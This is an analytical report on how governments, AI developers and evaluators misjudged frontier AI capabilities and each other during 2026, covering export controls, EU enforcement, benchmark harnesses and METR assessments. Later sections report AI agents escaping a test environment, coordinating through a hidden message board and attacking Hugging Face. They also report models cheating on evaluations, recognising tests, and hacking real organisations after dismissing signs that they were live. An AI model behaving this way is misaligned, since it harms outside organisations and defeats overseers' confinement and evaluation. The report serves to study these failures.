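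METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but by late November it had apparently not published a second report covering several companies. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models.

### How internal models changed the trend

METR published a study of Anthropic that autumn. From mid-August to late October, it examined the company's internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

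The study included four unreleased Anthropic models, one from 2022 and three from 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the first of the 2026 models in July, the next in August or September and the last in September or October. The July model had been finished for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. Such estimates are subjective, and Anthropic has cautioned that faster work on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

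Outsiders who guessed only that Anthropic had something better in-house would still have missed that progress had sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. With those models included, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its internal index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

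Even specialists had apparently expected a smaller acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But METR may now be overestimating the acceleration. It acknowledges that the effect might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and its staff disagreed about some of the findings.

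METR, which could compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An official with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

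METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up might hand competitors "a roadmap". Fearon described the same problem for states, where the evidence that would prove a state's strength could also help its rivals.

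Anthropic could confidentially give governments the details redacted from the public report, as it did with METR. McCandlish said policymakers find it difficult to get a strong sense of how fast AI progress is accelerating, which suggests that this sharing isn't happening enough.

### The Medicare portal

Governments can also be late to learn what a model has done. An OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

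The government learned of the incident after 84 days. OpenAI itself didn't know about it for the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. Even if OpenAI had reported the incident immediately, it would have shortened the delay by less than half.

A government that relies on companies to report incidents may overestimate how closely those companies watch their own systems. It can ask why OpenAI took days or weeks to report what it knew, but a rule requiring faster reporting wouldn't have helped during the longer period before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

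### What the public institutes have to work with

The public bodies best placed to examine models started with very different resources. The British government gave AISI's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023. In 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that later became CAISI, and the European Commission planned for more than 140 staff at its AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These figures give only a rough idea of each body's ability to test models, because they cover different periods and duties, and the AI Office's staff include lawyers and economists as well as technical specialists.

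The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it tests some models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. With those filters on, its testers might mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

But AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving AISI a chance to test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained why. AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

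British officials may therefore have known more about OpenAI's newest model that month than about Anthropic's, for reasons unrelated to AISI's skill or budget. CAISI also relies on voluntary cooperation to test closed models before release. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to a model, but it would still need enough technical staff to use that access well.

Testing a finished model also reveals little about how its developer uses it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can see how Anthropic works day to day, but METR is a non-profit, not a government body.

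### When officials expect too much

Officials who depend on companies for information can also overestimate a model, since a developer may gain customers and investors by making its technology sound powerful. After the Mythos announcement, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Other critics recalled 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release in full.

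Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed part of this criticism. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI called the model a step up from earlier ones but said such skills had already been improving rapidly. The testers had explicitly told the model to attack and given it access to the network.

The results were also narrower than some of the publicity suggested. According to the system card, the model could independently attack small company networks with weak security, such as those with no active defences. For its Firefox test, Anthropic removed the browser's main protective barrier and some other safeguards. Almost every successful attack used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed, although the model still beat its predecessors without them. An official who concluded that Mythos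 Preview could break into a well-defended bank would have gone beyond this evidence.

Claims about Mythos Preview also became stronger as they spread. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The news site heise online reported this as flaws in "every important software". Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, speculated that in the medium term there might be no unknown software flaws of the classic kind left. But someone still has to fix each flaw a model finds, and Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that 99% of those Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched in mid-April.

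Some Anthropic staff overestimated Mythos Preview at first, claiming in the early weeks of internal use that it had independently made major contributions to research. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If Anthropic had passed these claims to officials in early March, the government would have heard about the model sooner but might have thought it more capable than it was.

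## How do AI companies misjudge governments and regulators?

AI companies also have to judge what governments can do to them. A developer deciding whether to follow a rule has to estimate whether its overseer (the government, regulator or official institute that supervises it) would detect a violation, what the law would let the overseer do about it, and whether the overseer would be willing to act. That willingness can change within a day, even if the government has tolerated what the company is doing.

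### When does it pay to comply?

In a simple economic model of inspections, a company gains *g* by breaking a rule, the regulator catches it with probability *p*, and a company that is caught loses *F*. The average penalty is *pF*, so a company that cares only about money complies if *pF* is at least *g*.

The EU's AI Act caps most fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €30 billion would therefore face a maximum fine, *F*, of €900 million. If breaking a rule would save it €100 million, it should comply when the probability of receiving that fine, *p*, is at least 100/900, or about 11%.

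Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing the violation and, if it does, a 40% chance of imposing the full fine. The true *p* is 20%. The company estimates the chance of detection correctly but thinks the regulator is timid and puts the chance of a full fine at 10%, so it believes *p* is 5%. It breaks the rule because it expects a penalty of €45 million. The real expected penalty is €180 million, which leaves the company €80 million worse off on average than if it had complied.

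If the company instead believes *p* is 20% when it is really 5%, it complies and gives up an average profit of €55 million. The public benefits from a rule the regulator could hardly enforce, at least until the company discovers its mistake.

Many errors in estimating *p* don't change whether a company complies. A company that puts *p* at 15% when it is really 60% complies either way, because both figures are above 11%. Doubts about the size of the fine can matter more. If the company expects a fine of €90 million, a tenth of the maximum, it would break the rule even if it were certain to get caught.

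### How accurate are beliefs about enforcement?

In *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Gary Kleck and colleagues asked 1,500 residents of large American urban counties about the punishment of crime where they lived. The answers were almost unrelated to official figures.

Businesses can be badly informed too. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 American firms for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), and only 42% of respondents could identify a severe environmental penalty that the researchers had chosen from the respondents' industry. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. The firms greatly overestimated their chance of an audit. Letters about audits made them pay more tax, but the probability quoted in the letter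 made little difference, which the inspection model can't explain. The firms seem to have reacted more to the thought of an audit than to how likely it was.

A frontier developer has lawyers who follow regulators closely, so it should judge regulators better than a small firm in Uruguay does. But AI laws are so new that even good lawyers have very few past cases to learn from.

Volkswagen, a large company with a long record of enforcement to study, still got both *p* and *F* wrong. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The software worked well in the test it was designed to beat, and regulators noticed nothing for years.

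Outsiders found the problem by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, expected American diesel models to be clean when it paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars with measuring equipment in the back. Two Volkswagens were far over the emissions limit. The researchers published their results in 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its diesel models for the following year.

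Volkswagen later defended itself against shareholders by saying it had expected a modest fine. The largest comparable American penalty had been $100 million, which Hyundai and Kia paid in 2014 over 1.1 million cars. Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties in 2017, over about half as many cars. Its account is self-serving, because it needed to explain why it had not warned investors, but a manager could easily have relied on the earlier penalty.

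### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it generally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive the label publicly.

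Anthropic knew that the designation might come. On 26 February, before it did, Dario Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon was threatening to use the label and that Anthropic would refuse anyway. He may have underestimated how likely the Pentagon was to carry out the threat, but his refusal doesn't show that, because a company can expect a penalty and still think a principle is worth it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal judge paused it in one case, but an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend it in the other. Neither ruling settled whether the Pentagon had the legal power it claimed, so it is too early to say which side misjudged the law.

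The government's attitude then seemed to soften. The White House described a 17 April meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, Axios had reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newest models.

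There was also a warning sign in late April, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes. Officials evidently wanted the model for themselves but were nervous about who else had it.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later it shut off both models for every customer because the Commerce Department had forbidden it to let foreign nationals use them without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

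The order followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Politico's sources say instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

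The evidence that Anthropic was surprised is fairly good, though most of it comes from Anthropic's side. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that government testers had helped the company look for weaknesses in the safeguards in the weeks before. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and called the affair a misunderstanding.

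Recent policy gave Anthropic little reason to expect an order like this. On 2 June the White House had issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on new models. The former official Chris McGuire pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not even enforcing the controls on AI models it had inherited from President Biden.

According to Anthropic's side, officials called at 1 pm that day and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat. Amodei then argued in three calls with senior officials that they had misunderstood the problem. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

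The two sides disagree about the tone of these talks. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person familiar with Anthropic's position replied that there had been no begging or asking, only a deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. On either account, Anthropic knew by the afternoon that the government wanted the models offline, but left them online. It may have doubted that the government would act, or preferred a formal order that it could dispute.

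Anthropic seems to have misjudged how serious a jailbreak officials would tolerate. It had said at launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that it aimed to make them narrow or hard to find. Amazon's jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed that the government's response was out of proportion.

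Officials disagreed. One unnamed official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and thought they showed a serious vulnerability. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the export controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

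Even if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, it may have misjudged the government. Its arguments concerned how dangerous Fable 5 was, but it needed to predict the reaction of worried officials to a warning from Amazon. As with Volkswagen, the damaging evidence came from outsiders rather than official testers, although Anthropic had not hidden anything comparable.

Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was unpublished and that almost everything known about it was second-hand. One report, based on a single source, suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue, so if the report is true, the company spent the afternoon answering the wrong objection.

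### Legal power and practical power

A good lawyer might well have told Anthropic in May that the Commerce Department couldn't extend export controls to AI models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists several reasons. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that Congress thought the department didn't already have it.

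The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the security concern had a factual basis but calls a worldwide restriction on those grounds unprecedented.

None of this helped Anthropic keep its models online. It disagreed with the order but complied at once, and a customer with employees in Canada brought the legal challenge that Mayer Brown describes. On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days. A court might have needed much longer to decide the case. A company that considers only what a government may lawfully do will therefore underestimate what the government can do before a judge intervenes.

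### The EU's first requests for information

The EU took its first enforcement steps much more predictably. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date companies had known for two years. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

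Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked about security, external testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

It is unknown whether any of these companies were surprised. Some of the 30 may have thought nobody would check, while others may not have realised that the rules applied to them. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved more as if they expected scrutiny. Both told the European Commission about security incidents that summer before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. By late November the Commission had asked both for more details, including how many incidents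 there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

A company could also have mistaken the requests for optional ones, because they were titled "Simple request for information" and, for some AI systems, the law lets companies decline to answer a simple request. According to Mondaq, requests to developers of general-purpose models are legally binding, and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines.

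The Office's ability to detect false answers is harder to judge. In May, before it had enforcement powers, the Commission met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview but did not get access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission has since added 38 staff to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. If so, a company that estimated *p* from the Office's new legal powers alone would probably overestimate it.

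### Do AI companies overestimate regulators?

Clear cases in AI are hard to find, partly because a company that complies needlessly causes no scandal for anyone to investigate. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 may be an example. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in late June 2026 OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers.

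Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, and the June executive order described cooperation as voluntary. If Mayer Brown's doubts about the law are justified, OpenAI might have been able to refuse and win in court. But it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline, so a short delay may have been the safer choice even if OpenAI judged the law correctly.

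Developers' fear of intervention could also leave governments knowing less about AI models. Axios suggested in June that American developers might become wary of showing their most capable models. It named no company that had done so, and Anthropic kept releasing new models. A developer that held back a model for this reason could still use it internally.

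## How well do developers know what their own models can do?

A frontier developer usually knows its own model better than any regulator or competitor does. But it can't tell what the model can do by inspecting its weights, so it has to test the model on tasks, much as an outsider would.

### What a low score means

When a model solves a problem without cheating, the tester learns that it can solve problems of that kind. A failure is less informative, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to elicit it. A score achieved without cheating is therefore a lower bound on capability, and better elicitation can raise the score.

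A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and passes on its moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The alternative uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when a game gets long.

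| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who used the standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that can finish nearly every game.

OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. OpenAI's staff write in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the result "puzzled" them because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public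 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI adds that low scores on a public benchmark had surprised it before, for a similar reason.

OpenAI sells Astra, so it prefers the higher score. ARC Prize reports both scores but keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The standard score is probably better for comparing companies. The higher score is a better guide to what a customer could do with Astra, though even it may be too low for tasks where nobody has tried as hard to get good results.

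### When tests run out of hard tasks

A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, so a much more capable successor would score about the same. METR's time horizons have a similar limit. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If the model completes most of even the longest tasks, none are long enough to show where its success rate falls to half, so METR has to extrapolate.

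In June 2026 METR also had to decide how to count attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and its time horizon depended almost entirely on METR's decision.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
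|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting them as successes credits the model with software skills it may not have, so the score is no longer a lower bound. The choice also affects rankings. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, but at 270 hours it would have been far ahead of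 Opus 4.6.

METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. From these it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, but an evaluator who uses the trend to interpret unclear results will tend to conclude that the trend is continuing, and could miss a sudden jump.

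### When a model recognises a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Such evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025. That increase doesn't show that the model performed differently when it recognised a test. But a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. It might also behave more safely than it does elsewhere, and its developer would then overestimate how safe it is.

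Good results are harder to interpret if a model may recognise that it is being tested. After one of its models broke out of a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may well be much better at staying within limits, but it would get the same score if it did so only when it recognised a test.

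METR gave a similar warning in June. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. But METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have often expected too little from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts it surveys had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also underestimated AI on their own test. They had expected that a model able to solve the games might still need many more moves than a person. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

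Insiders seem to have judged better how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up at Anthropic surprised the METR team, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already estimated 1.5 times or more in a system card about six weeks earlier.

Even with inside information, Anthropic didn't have a precise answer. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it.

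### The programmers who thought they were faster

METR's best-known experiment found an error in the other direction. Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether the programmers could use AI tools. Because the assignment was random, a large difference in average completion time was probably due to the tools.

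The programmers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach notes that even after doing the tasks, they believed they had worked faster with AI.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) now estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI slowed the programmers down.

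METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were dropping out. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and struggled to measure how long tasks took people who ran several AI agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, it thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. A belief that was wrong in early 2025 may therefore have become true by early 2026.

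Programmers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large time saving. The data are incomplete, so this result is only suggestive.

These results are a reason to be careful with what AI companies' staff report, such as the 12-fold productivity gain Anthropic employees described in autumn 2026. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The 2025 trial shows that experienced professionals can misjudge even whether AI is saving them time. It tested far weaker tools on only 16 people, though, so it can't show that the Anthropic employees were wrong.

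### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack.

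People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents shared information, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it praised OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

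On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team fixed the problems it knew about, wiped the message board as a side effect, and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

OpenAI dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, while Hugging Face's own account, reported by Fortune (2026), starts on 9 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch that day, still unaware that the agents were its own, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate properly. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it already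 had. OpenAI then realised that it was investigating the attack Hugging Face had announced, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's basic mistake was to assume that its test environment would confine models whose hacking skills it was still trying to measure. It also treated the early warning signs as faults to repair, and the people repairing them lacked information that colleagues already had. Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were, because published accounts list the alerts that mattered and leave out the rest. But OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have led it to respond sooner.

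OpenAI also had a poor idea of how many agents were involved. METR found that about 700 took part in the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously assumed one or two. In May, METR's Frontier Risk Report had called a small rogue deployment plausible. OpenAI says the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any one of them could have alone. A benchmark that scores each agent separately would miss that ability.

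When OpenAI reviewed old records, it found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the training environment had become more common during a run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had rewarded some of those attempts. The difficulty of the test made the problem worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

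Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the signs in May and June.

### What Anthropic and Google found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each one, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. Neither company had noticed the incidents, nor had the two affected organisations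 that Anthropic had reached by 30 July.

The models mostly acted on the same false information. At one point Mythos 5 correctly wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. The model mistook the real world for a test and did real damage, which differs from researchers' usual worry that a model will recognise a test and behave well only during it.

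While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its hurry to publish, which had led it to rely on a search by AI agents, and admitted that it had taken Claude's statements about its beliefs at face value. Anthropic then checked about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

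Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had identified two recurring problems in Claude's behavior, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Claude had explained away evidence that it was on the live internet, and it had been willing to take potentially harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

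Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular also ran. Google says the model mistook the real websites for part of the test and stopped each time once it detected the error. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July.

| Developer | When the incident happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
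|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Google, three incidents | May | Apparently late July | September |

OpenAI underestimated what its models could do, since they got out of an environment it had meant to be closed. Anthropic and Google were mainly wrong about their test environments. Claude used basic techniques that wouldn't have surprised anyone who had read its test results, but Anthropic wrongly thought Claude had nothing real to use them on. Checking the internet connection would therefore have prevented Anthropic's incidents, while better capability tests would have done little to help.

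A developer may also have known about an incident long before announcing it. OpenAI was slow to learn of the Medicare incident, but it knew that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and chose not to say so until Reuters reported it. Google told the Wall Street Journal that its incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. If Google first heard about them from Irregular, it was unaware of them for about two months, then knew about them for almost two more without telling the public.

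## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race safer?

In some mathematical models of technology races, correcting a misjudgement about a rival makes a disaster more likely. Competitors in these models can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and what they know about one another affects how many they take. The models differ on when this knowledge makes a race safer, mainly because they represent luck differently and because competitors can respond to each other in only some of them.

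### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. A random draw gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

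A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. That gain is small compared with the usual differences in capability if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.5, it is enough to beat any rival that stays completely safe.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

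The paper works out what the teams would choose in a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. It does this for three levels of information, and the two-team case is the easiest to follow.

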